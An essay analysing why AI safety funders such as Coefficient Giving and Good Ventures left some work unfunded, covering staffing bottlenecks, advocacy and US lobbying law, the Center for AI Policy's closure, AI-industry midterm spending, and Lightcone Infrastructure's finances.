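New donors help most if they judge grants for themselves. In its October 2025 appeal for more AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent fund, had been supporting technical research while Coefficient was slow to do so. Donors who rely on Coefficient's advice take up some of its scarce staff time, though very little if they add money to a grant that staff have already investigated. Coefficient called the whole field underfunded in the appeal, but in the hiring notice a few months later it named people, not funding, as its biggest bottleneck. Both can be true because a staff shortage at the main funder can leave researchers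 without enough money.

### Too few projects and people

More staff would not help much without good projects to fund. Favaloro agreed in a forum comment that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical giving, but added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants there were. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* claims that most of the activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them.

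This seems to contradict Coefficient's statement in spring 2026 that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. The difference may lie in how much work an opportunity needs before it is ready for a grant. In late 2024 the researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing time. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software is correct. A team with no time to talk to Gross would have seen a lack of ambitious proposals that was partly due to its own shortage of staff.

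The first round of the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a rough idea of how many researchers want this kind of money. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101, or about one in eight, and announced 60 grantees. If all 60 came from the shortlist, at most 41 shortlisted proposals went without money. The institute's standards may differ from Coefficient's, so these numbers don't show how many proposals Coefficient would have wanted.

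Many people want to enter the field. MATS has far more applicants than places, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. New researchers often struggle to find a mentor, which suggests that the field lacks people experienced enough to supervise others or run an organisation. Money can't produce such people in a year, but higher salaries can attract some from AI companies, and Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to offer higher pay. Coefficient is also paying to train more people. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and helps start new organisations, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years.

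Staff time was probably the tightest limit on technical giving in 2025, because spending rose quickly once Open Philanthropy hired a few people and asked for proposals. A shortage of founders and senior researchers matters more in 2026, and it adds to the pressure on staff, who now spend much of their time looking for such people.

### Neglected areas within technical research

A general shortage of staff doesn't rule out exclusions of particular kinds of technical work, but Open Philanthropy's 2025 request set out preferences rather than exclusions. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund some areas and set a high bar for three others: new designs that would make AI models easier to understand, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and wholly new approaches to aligning AI much smarter than people. It advised anyone with a choice to avoid these three, but it was willing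 to consider them. It also expected to fund some research outside the request's 21 areas.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without him, the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The colleague suspected that other areas of similar size still needed someone to take charge of them.

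Information security is a clear example. It includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, from theft. Open Philanthropy recognised early that this work was important, but for years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it. Berger thought the organisation had probably been too slow to hire someone. By March 2025 it had made a number of grants for this work and was planning more.

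The commenter who had sent Coefficient the list of possible grantmakers made a similar point about research on the hardest problems in alignment. After three calls with its staff, the commenter thought Coefficient was able to fund this research but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood the reasoning behind it. The commenter also thought that hiring one person who did could roughly double the amount of well-directed money. Such a hire would make no difference if a donor had forbidden the work.

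It is harder to tell a lack of expertise from a considered judgement that the work is weak. An evaluator who knows an area well might still reject most of its proposals, as Open Philanthropy reportedly did with agent foundations. Mendel's arrival led to more grants for theory, which suggests that a lack of expertise was at least part of the problem there. The grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute are further evidence that Coefficient has no rule against mathematical work, but they don't show that it now agrees with its critics about which problems are hardest.

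## Political advocacy and right-leaning policy groups

Todd's list of work that Good Ventures doesn't fund includes political campaigns and Republican-leaning think tanks. US law restricts campaigning and lobbying whatever the donor thinks of them, but Open Philanthropy still recommended millions of dollars for one advocacy group. No law singles out conservative think tanks, so a funder that avoids them must have another reason.

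### What US law lets donors pay for

*Lobbying* means asking lawmakers to support or oppose particular legislation, or asking the public to urge lawmakers to do so. *Campaigning* means helping or opposing a candidate for office. An organisation's legal form determines how much of either it may do.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Campaigning | Effect on donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Penalty tax on lobbying and on grants earmarked for it | Forbidden | Gifts are deductible |
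| 501(c)(3) public charity | A limited share of spending | Forbidden | Gifts are deductible |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Unlimited | Allowed if it isn't the main activity | No deduction; names usually stay private |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | No deduction; names become public |

The Good Ventures Foundation can still pay for much of what an advocacy group does, including research, events and public education about AI risk. It can also give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. If it gives to a 501(c)(4), it has to restrict the grant to charitable purposes and monitor the spending.

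A public charity can choose a formula that lets it spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that closed in 2025, needed about $1.6 million a year. As a charity, it could have spent about $230,000 of that on lobbying, or 14%. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), so it had no such limit, but its donors could not deduct their gifts.

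Donors can avoid most of these restrictions by giving through a different legal vehicle. Tuna and Moskovitz can give their own money to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC, and Coefficient already awards some of its grants through a 501(c)(4). Donors who do this give up the tax deduction. If a deduction is worth 35 cents per dollar, giving $1 million to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor as much as giving about $1.54 million to a charity, so lobbying has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better use of the money. But the law also caps deductions at a share of income, so people giving away most of a fortune may already have reached the cap, in which case they would lose no deduction.

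In *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* (2025), Tristan Williams, a former member of CAIP's policy team, estimates that these rules prevent 501(c)(4) groups from receiving about 38% of US giving. The estimate adds up the shares of giving that come from foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes. It is probably too high, since foundations can support a 501(c)(4)'s charitable projects. Legal limits don't explain why a donor with several funding vehicles would turn down an advocacy group altogether.

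### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers without political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI models and created a small government office that could block a model's release. By May 2025, CAIP had ten employees and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, but it had only about $150,000 left, enough for five weeks. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, but too little came in. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* listed the projects the staff were hurrying to finish as they wound the group down.

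Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 several donors sent CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and that CAIP spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but only one hour raising the money to pay them. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, a research institute and two individual donors all turned it down. Some said that other opportunities looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

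A shared low opinion of CAIP among funders fits the refusals from eight separate sources of money better than a budget cap or the Good Ventures exits of 2024. A cap at one funder can't explain all eight refusals, and CAIP's main institutional supporter had been the Survival and Flourishing Fund, not Good Ventures. But if several funders had asked the same few people about CAIP, their refusals were not independent judgements, and eight may be little more informative than two.

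Williams at first blamed a general opposition to advocacy. While preparing the post-mortem, Williams heard from several people who knew the funders that CAIP's shortcomings mattered more than opposition to advocacy or fixed quotas for kinds of work. CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Two founding members left early, partly because the staff disagreed about CAIP's direction. None of the people Williams heard from thought CAIP had done more harm than good, and Williams still believed that funders set too high a bar for advocacy.

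One of those who left was Thomas Larsen, a co-founder well known in AI safety. A reader commenting on the appeal guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left. Green-Lowe came to think this was most of the explanation. He said Larsen had found political change harder than expected and preferred research and writing. If Green-Lowe is right, the funders relied heavily on one person's change of mind, though a founder's doubts about whether the plan can work are relevant evidence.

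One large donor told Green-Lowe that it estimated how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He replied that CAIP's bill was less likely to pass than other groups' bills but would do far more good. A group's value also depends on how much it changes a bill's chance of passing. Raising the chance of an ambitious bill worth 100 units of good from 1% to 2% is worth 1 unit, the same as raising the chance of a modest bill worth 10 units from 40% to 50%. Nobody can measure that change when a bill is so unlikely to pass, so two careful evaluators could easily disagree by a factor of ten about CAIP's value without either being biased against advocacy.

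Another reader suspected, without being confident, that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. This is hard to test, and there is at least one counterexample. Jaan Tallinn helped fund CAIP even though he was an early investor in Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

### Researchers, advocates and grantmakers

Green-Lowe thought CAIP's troubles were part of a wider mistake. His seven-part series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) argues that the field pays for far more policy research than it can use, because too few people present the results to politicians.

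He used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He kept his list private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people who do both kinds of work.

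Green-Lowe argued for hiring more advocates because research helps only by making advocacy more effective. He compared researchers to a surveyor, who is useful to a crew of 1,000 builders but should help put up walls on a crew of two. He also listed policy proposals that researchers had published years earlier and that nobody had since drafted as legislation or promoted in Congress.

The comparison is weaker where research reaches officials directly. Williams admits that research and advocacy aren't clearly separate and that some think tanks work closely with policymakers. Every advocate in the field can also use the same report, while an advocate can meet only a limited number of people. A funder can't tell from the ratio alone whether the next advocate would do more good than the next researcher.

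Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to grantmakers favouring people like themselves. At five major funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 staff with research backgrounds and 5 with experience of political advocacy. To reach the 5, he counted someone with two to four years in politics as half an expert and someone with about a year as 15% of one. The total includes posts that Longview had advertised but not yet filled.

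Someone who has never worked in Congress may well misjudge a lobbying proposal. But the staffing could also result from the funders' strategy, since an organisation that intends to fund research will hire people who understand research. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP. If Green-Lowe is right, the remedy is similar to the one for neglected areas of technical research, where hiring a specialist led to more grants.

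Funders also have strategic reasons to set a high bar. Advocacy can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law, and Congress rarely repeals laws. Green-Lowe has estimated that an average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. A clumsy meeting could use up most of that time and make the staffer less willing to see the next group. Williams answers that politicians will fight over AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that a well-run event makes a lawmaker more likely to attend another. Outreach can probably have either effect, which is a stronger reason to choose groups carefully than to limit their number.

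### Advocacy groups that found support

Several groups doing similar work survived. The table summarises Williams's account of their position in mid-2025.

| Group | Main approach | Funding in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbying on a broad range of AI issues | Large grants through Open Philanthropy |
| Encode | Federal and state bills, some grassroots work | A large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund; seeking more |
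| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | National security and control of AI chips | Survival and Flourishing Fund; seeking more |
| Secure AI Project | State safety bills in California and New York | Seeking money for 2026 and 2027 |
| PauseAI US | Grassroots lobbying for a treaty banning superhuman AI | Seeking more |

Americans for Responsible Innovation is the most useful comparison with CAIP. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* records a grant of $3 million over two years and describes the recipient as an advocacy organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation general support* records another $3 million over two years for a nonprofit that promotes AI issues, develops policy and runs educational programmes. The two grants total $3 million a year, nearly twice what CAIP needed. Williams attributes the first grant to Good Ventures,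 so Good Ventures' donors had no objection in principle to an organisation that lobbies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had more people with conventional policy experience than CAIP and also worked on AI's present harms, while CAIP spoke openly about catastrophe and wanted licensing rules that Congress was unlikely to pass. Open Philanthropy may have thought CAIP was weaker, or it may have preferred moderate proposals to radical ones. Comparing two groups can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that Open Philanthropy did not exclude all advocacy.

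The budget test also counts against a spending cap as the reason CAIP went unfunded. CAIP closed the year Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments more than doubled, to $351 million, and its whole budget would have been less than 0.5% of that total. A cap tight enough to exclude CAIP would also have stopped many other grants.

Williams's best guess is that lobbying receives about 2.5% of AI safety money, with a 90% range of 1% to 15%. On Manifund's total for 2025, 2.5% would be about $14 million. A high bar and tax rules that discourage donors could explain such a small share. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP more than once, announced that it would put limits on grants to 501(c)(4) organisations.

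### AI money in the 2026 midterms

After CAIP closed, much larger sums went into politics, mainly from the AI industry. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI regulation, with commitments of more than $100 million. An OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI supplied much of its money. Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, works through super PACs and a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026.

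The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign records (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The spending on his race would have kept CAIP open for 13 years, and it exceeds Williams's best guess of about $20 million for a full year of AI safety lobbying. Bores thought the attention had at least made AI a more prominent issue.

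Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still held $34 million. Bot Mutiny also reports that the network had passed more than $30 million through newly formed Delaware companies, which a watchdog said broke disclosure rules. Super PACs must name their donors and report their spending, but paying through other companies can make it harder to see where the money ends up.

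The industry did poorly in races where its money could have mattered. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). In the first twelve competitive races with a result, the super PACs backed the losing side in nine, and they spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. White explains in a longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), that the super PACs won every race in which their candidate was already safe. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First celebrated the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against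 regulation.

These results are weak evidence about whether philanthropists should pay for advocacy. Candidates lose for many reasons, and White's figures mix AI with cryptocurrency. Lobbying also differs from campaigning, because an advocate who has spent years getting to know congressional staff can help with a bill whoever wins the election. Anthropic's money is an imperfect substitute for an independent donor's, because Anthropic sells AI and has its own interest in how Congress regulates it.

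### Press and political attacks

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which stood to gain from some forms of regulation. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, thought the fellows should not draft legislation on subjects where their backers might profit.

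Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, didn't select fellows for their views on AI risk and didn't place them in particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from that organisation. Both he and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress. The critics had a reasonable point about disclosure, but they did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to benefit an AI company.

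The story then spread to more hostile outlets. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, published in the John Birch Society's magazine, The New American, repeated the charges. It put a grant to the Center for AI Safety at $5.2 billion, about nine times what Good Ventures gave to all causes through Open Philanthropy in 2023. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles nonprofits and their donors, describes Coefficient Giving as left-of-centre.

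A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought that this kind of coverage had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but did not know whether it had influenced CAIP's funders. The timing suggests that it was not the main reason CAIP lost its funding. CAIP raised money easily in 2024, after the Politico story, and lost support in 2025, when its own press coverage had already improved. Green-Lowe credited that improvement to his staff's work with journalists, while one of Williams's reviewers thought reporters had turned their attention to the AI companies as the industry became more powerful in Washington.

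Good Ventures also kept funding the programme at the centre of Politico's criticism. More than a year after the story, Muehlhauser named Horizon's fellows among the work that Good Ventures supported directly. The bad publicity may still have made it harder for new and unfamiliar groups to get funding, since the donor would have to defend them without knowing them well.

### Grants to right-leaning groups

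The clearest record of support for a right-leaning group concerns the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy* records a grant of $552,500 for research and advocacy to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* records a later grant of $423,500 for the same work. An exit grant is a final payment that gives a grantee time to adjust when a funder leaves. Todd later named the foundation as an example of the Republican-leaning think tanks that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

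A commenter on the forum thread about lost Good Ventures funding had asked for examples of right-of-centre policy work that Open Philanthropy had supported. These two grants are an example, and they disprove the claim that Open Philanthropy would never fund anything even slightly right of centre. They also show that it ended its support, but an exit grant doesn't reveal whether the donor objected to the group's politics or the staff were disappointed with its work.

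Critics have named hardly any right-leaning groups that applied and were refused. Habryka knew of one or two right-of-centre projects that eventually found money elsewhere, and he thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had slightly hindered them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had considered those projects weak. Without the projects' names, outsiders can't compare them with the centrist or left-leaning groups that Open Philanthropy funded.

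Habryka said the reason was that Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with conservative causes. Moskovitz has given heavily to Democratic campaigns, so the motive is plausible. But Muehlhauser confirmed only a partial limit, and Moskovitz may have had a narrower objection, perhaps to particular groups or to work that would help Republicans win elections. A narrower objection would fit with his support for Horizon, which places fellows with both parties.

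Muehlhauser disputed that the limit left much good work unfunded. He wrote that most people in AI governance lean left, so reaching conservatives was especially urgent, and that his team had looked for suitable groups for years. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, but groups good enough to recommend were lacking. If he is right, Good Ventures excluded some right-leaning work without creating much of a funding gap.

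Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy saw few good candidates because its earlier choices had kept them away. A conservative policy expert who hears that the field's largest funder avoids the right has little reason to found an AI safety group, and the lack of applicants then looks to staff like a lack of talent. He added that outside donors decline most of the proposals Open Philanthropy sends them, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently found money for the right-of-centre work it liked.

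Muehlhauser and Habryka disagree about how many good groups would exist if Good Ventures had never set the limit, which nobody can observe directly. Muehlhauser is better placed to know what his team received, while Habryka may know more about people who never applied, though he gave few details. The shortage of conservatives in AI safety began before the exclusion, so the exclusion can't be its only cause.

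The tests still suggest that an exclusion, rather than a cap, is why Good Ventures didn't fund this work itself. The limit applied to one political direction, remained while AI safety spending doubled in 2025, and loosened that October because the donors changed their minds. Open Philanthropy also offered opportunities of this kind to other donors, so a lack of staff time or a low opinion of the work can't explain all the grants Good Ventures didn't make. It is much less clear how much funding the work still lacked after other donors had contributed.

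Some right-leaning groups may not have wanted the money. A think tank that needs the trust of Republican officials could lose more than it gains by taking a grant from a prominent Democratic donor, particularly when conservative websites already describe the funder as left-wing. Muehlhauser wrote that some organisations have more impact when most or all of their money comes from sources other than Open Philanthropy, and that some prefer donors without its connections to AI companies. He did not say how many of these organisations were conservative.

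The Foundation for American Innovation accepted at least two grants, so not every right-leaning group was reluctant to take them. The October 2025 relaxation should help identify the groups that were, because those protecting their standing with Republicans would still look for other donors.

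## Rationalist community institutions and research on digital minds

From 2024, Good Ventures also avoided funding rationalist community institutions and research on digital minds, although US law does little to stop foundations from funding either. The institutions are the websites, venues, workshops and conferences that serve the network around LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has published enough about its finances for readers to compare the loss of Good Ventures' funding with its other troubles.

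### Why some donors count community institutions as AI safety work

Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a more specialised site for research on making AI do what people intend, and Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that it rents out for conferences and training programmes. Lightcone does little AI safety research itself, but its supporters count what it does as AI safety work because many researchers discover the field, learn it and publish in it through these places. Lightcone's late-2024 appeal for donations, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn the subject from public material, if that was possible at all, and that by 2020 many people needed only 20 to 30 hours of reading on LessWrong.

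Open Philanthropy tried to measure this influence by asking people it thought were doing promising work what had helped them get there. It surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and 350 in 2023. In the first survey, it gave more weight to people whose work it rated highly, then compared each organisation's cost with its influence. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, cost $88. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, cost $273, the most of the five programmes in the published results. The large gap on this measure between LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, both rationalist institutions, is a reason to judge such institutions individually.

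Eli Rose, who evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, replied publicly to the 2024 appeal. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, but warned that the surveys were bad at detecting harm because they went to people who had ended up doing good work. The surveys also measured average past effects, while a donor needs to know the effect of additional money. Because LessWrong's users write most of its content without pay, Rose guessed that its returns diminish perhaps 3 to 10 times more steeply than those of many other grantees. He called this number very made-up, but a difference that large could easily erase LessWrong's twofold lead over 80,000 Hours.

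Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks LessWrong would die within three or four years if development slowed sharply. An earlier version of the site had moderators and working servers but hardly any new development, and it declined quickly, partly because it was slow to adapt to mobile phones. That is a fair reason to fund some development, but it doesn't show how much a donor should fund.

### Lightcone's money before and after 2024

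Lightcone expanded when money was plentiful. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records September 2022 grants of $4.5 million over two years. FTX gave about $4 million that year and encouraged Lightcone to grow quickly. Lightcone then bought the hotel for $16.5 million with a mortgage from Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor. According to Habryka, the sale went through on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

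Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. During that year it cut its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million. Open Philanthropy then made two more grants. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates them to October and gives a total of $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else.

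| Source | 2022 and 2023 | Since mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.5M over two years, then $2.96M over two years | No new grants |
| FTX | About $4M | None; its estate received a $1.7M settlement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One of three main funders | Still a funder, but pays only half of what its evaluators recommend |
| Individual donors and public appeals | $1M each from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb; smaller gifts | Just over $2M from the first appeal, at least $1.46M from the second |
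| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | Lightcone did not apply | One grant in mid-2025 |
| Lighthaven's clients | No figure | $1.8M in 2024, $3.2M in 2025 |

In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. It had already cut salaries by half on average for six to eight months, and Habryka had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000. The appeal raised just over $2 million. Further grants in mid-2025 let Lightcone pay overdue mortgage interest without taking out a loan.

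A year later Lightcone Infrastructure asked for donations again, with less than a month's spending in reserve. It needed $2 million to carry on as before in 2026, hoped for $3 million, and expected to close and sell Lighthaven if it got less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised. Lightcone also accepts gifts by other routes, so it may have raised more. If it didn't, it passed the $1.4 million minimum by about $57,000 but was still more than $500,000 short of the $2 million it needed.

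Lightcone kept its websites and Lighthaven going throughout. It also took on new projects, including the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. The main work it cut back was on tools that help donors choose grants together. Its software had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others distribute more than $100 million, and Lightcone had also run its own grant programme, Lightspeed Grants.

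Habryka said he stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy would fund only LessWrong. Lightspeed was meant to bring new donors into the field, so the refusal to fund it may have made it harder to replace Good Ventures' money later. When Habryka complained in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2024 decision, Moskovitz agreed that the field had lost valuable time in finding other donors and accepted much of the responsibility.

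### The exclusion, FTX and the hotel

By Lightcone's rough arithmetic, FTX caused more of its lost income than the exclusion did. In 2022, FTX, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each provided a third of its funding. The money from FTX and Open Philanthropy disappeared, and half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's third, or a sixth of the total, now goes towards the FTX settlement. Lightcone therefore lost five sixths of its funding. Open Philanthropy accounts for 40% of that loss and FTX for 60%.

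FTX still affects Lightcone's budget because of the settlement. FTX's estate sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, then Lightcone's legal parent, on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation paid the $1.7 million settlement as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn now withholds half of each grant that the fund's evaluators recommend, until the total withheld reaches $1.29 million. Lightcone also spent roughly $600,000 on lawyers, about 15% of what FTX had given it.

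These fractions measure lost income, but the FTX money all came in 2022, and a cautious organisation might not have relied on getting it again. The effect of the exclusion depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given. If Open Philanthropy had renewed its support for LessWrong at the 2023 rate, Lightcone would have received about $1.3 million a year. That is nearly two thirds of the $2 million Lightcone needed for 2026 and almost all of the $1.4 million it needed to survive.

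But Open Philanthropy might not have renewed at that rate. Rose wrote that Good Ventures left the area before his team had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and he was unsure what it would have decided. Lightcone has said that the staff who evaluated it believe it is probably still highly cost-effective. Rose was more cautious, praising LessWrong and the Alignment Forum but expressing no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. So the exclusion plausibly cost Lightcone between nothing and about $1.3 million a year, and Rose's praise for LessWrong makes the upper half of that range more likely.

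The hotel, Lighthaven, took $1.4 million, or 45%, of the donations that covered Lightcone's 2025 shortfall. Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned that year, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. LessWrong and the other projects accounted for $1.7 million of the shortfall. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million, which left $400,000 to cover. The remaining $1 million was Lighthaven interest due in 2024 that Lightcone had put off. Lightcone blamed the late payment on the disruption that followed FTX's collapse, so that $1 million is partly an FTX cost as well.

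Lightcone could probably reduce Lighthaven's deficit by charging more. For many bookings, it asks clients the most they would pay, estimates its own extra cost, and sets the price halfway between. On average, clients value an event at twice the extra cost, so if an event costs Lightcone $10,000, the client values it at $20,000 and pays $15,000. If the same ratio held for all of 2025's revenue, clients received about $4.3 million of value for $3.2 million. The difference is more than twice the deficit. A commenter on the 2024 appeal suggested charging regular clients nearly their maximum while Lightcone was in danger, since they would lose the whole benefit if it closed. This would shift some of the burden to other AI safety groups, because many of the clients are AI safety nonprofits.

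One of those clients, the researcher training programme MATS, paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS, so some of Good Ventures' money may have reached Lighthaven as rent, even though Good Ventures would not give Lightcone a grant. MATS has since decided to move its summer programme to its own building. Lightcone expects other clients to pay more per day eventually, but it does not expect to replace all of the bookings in 2026.

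Personal ties also limited Lightcone's funding. About half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators have had to abstain from recommending it, often because they are friends with its staff. Habryka helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, so Lightcone never applied there.

### What the dates show

Lightcone's money ran out more than a year before Good Ventures announced its decision, so the exclusion can't have started the crisis, though it did make recovery harder. The 2023 grants were meant to last until about October 2025, but Open Philanthropy had made them early, only 13 months into the previous two-year grant period. Without the exclusion, Open Philanthropy might have given more early again in late 2024, when Lightcone was making its first public appeal.

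The announcement of June 2024 cannot account for Lighthaven's loss of funding, because eight months earlier Open Philanthropy had already stopped supporting everything at Lightcone except LessWrong and some exploratory work. If Habryka is right that reputation was already affecting Open Philanthropy's decisions in 2023, the exit grant may have been an early result of the donors' preferences. It could also have reflected a judgement about the projects themselves.

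That June, Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) repeated a Guardian report that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at Lighthaven events. Outside groups organise nearly all of the events there, so a donor to the venue can be blamed for speakers whom neither the donor nor Lightcone chose. The coverage probably came too late to cause the decision, since Good Ventures had told grantees before it told the public, but it was an example of what Moskovitz wanted to avoid.

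A cap on AI safety spending poorly explains why Lightcone gets no grants from Coefficient. The $2 million Lightcone needed for 2026 is about 0.2% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety that year. Coefficient more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025 and still gave Lightcone no new grants. Open Philanthropy announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures had relaxed some of its limits, but the announcement didn't mention rationalist institutions. Two months later, Lightcone said that Coefficient still couldn't recommend grants to it.

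### Donors who doubted the work

Some people free of Good Ventures' constraints also decided to give Lightcone little or nothing. One donor had given it $100,000 the year before but gave nothing in late 2025, because they had lost enthusiasm for most of its new projects, especially its efforts to influence public opinion. They still thought LessWrong was great. A commenter a year earlier held almost the opposite view, that Lighthaven deserved support but LessWrong drew writers away from their own blogs and encouraged groupthink. Both wanted to support only part of Lightcone, which they couldn't do by giving to the whole organisation.

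Another evaluator thought Lightcone was good but not the best use of money. The evaluator imagined ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth an average of 1 unit per donation. If Lightcone makes all ten 20% better, a donation to it is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 units. That is twice the average, but less than the 5 units from well-chosen policy work. The numbers are invented, but they show how a donor can believe Lightcone helps the whole field and still reasonably give elsewhere.

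People also disagree about whether Lightcone's influence is good. Habryka estimated that Lightcone deserved about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, while the scenario's team put its share closer to 15%. The scenario got more than 9 million views, but Habryka thought its predicted timeline was too short and wasn't certain that the attention had done good. One couple worried that politicians might take AI risk less seriously if they associated it with eccentric internet writers instead of eminent professors. Their worry resembles Moskovitz's concern about reputation, but they still gave $10,000.

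These doubts limited what Lightcone could raise, but they don't explain why Open Philanthropy stopped funding it, because by Rose's account the funder never finished its own evaluation. The doubts matter more for deciding how much of Lightcone's shortfall is a funding gap. If the bar for funding is high enough, the $2 million needed to maintain its current work might qualify even though the extra $1 million for new projects would not.

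### Who pays for research on digital minds

Digital minds research had much less funding to lose in 2024. Some groups, such as Rethink Priorities, did lose funding, but the exclusion mainly stopped a programme before it began. Moskovitz understood that the field didn't yet need much money, and he wanted its next donor to help explain the work to the public as well as pay for it.

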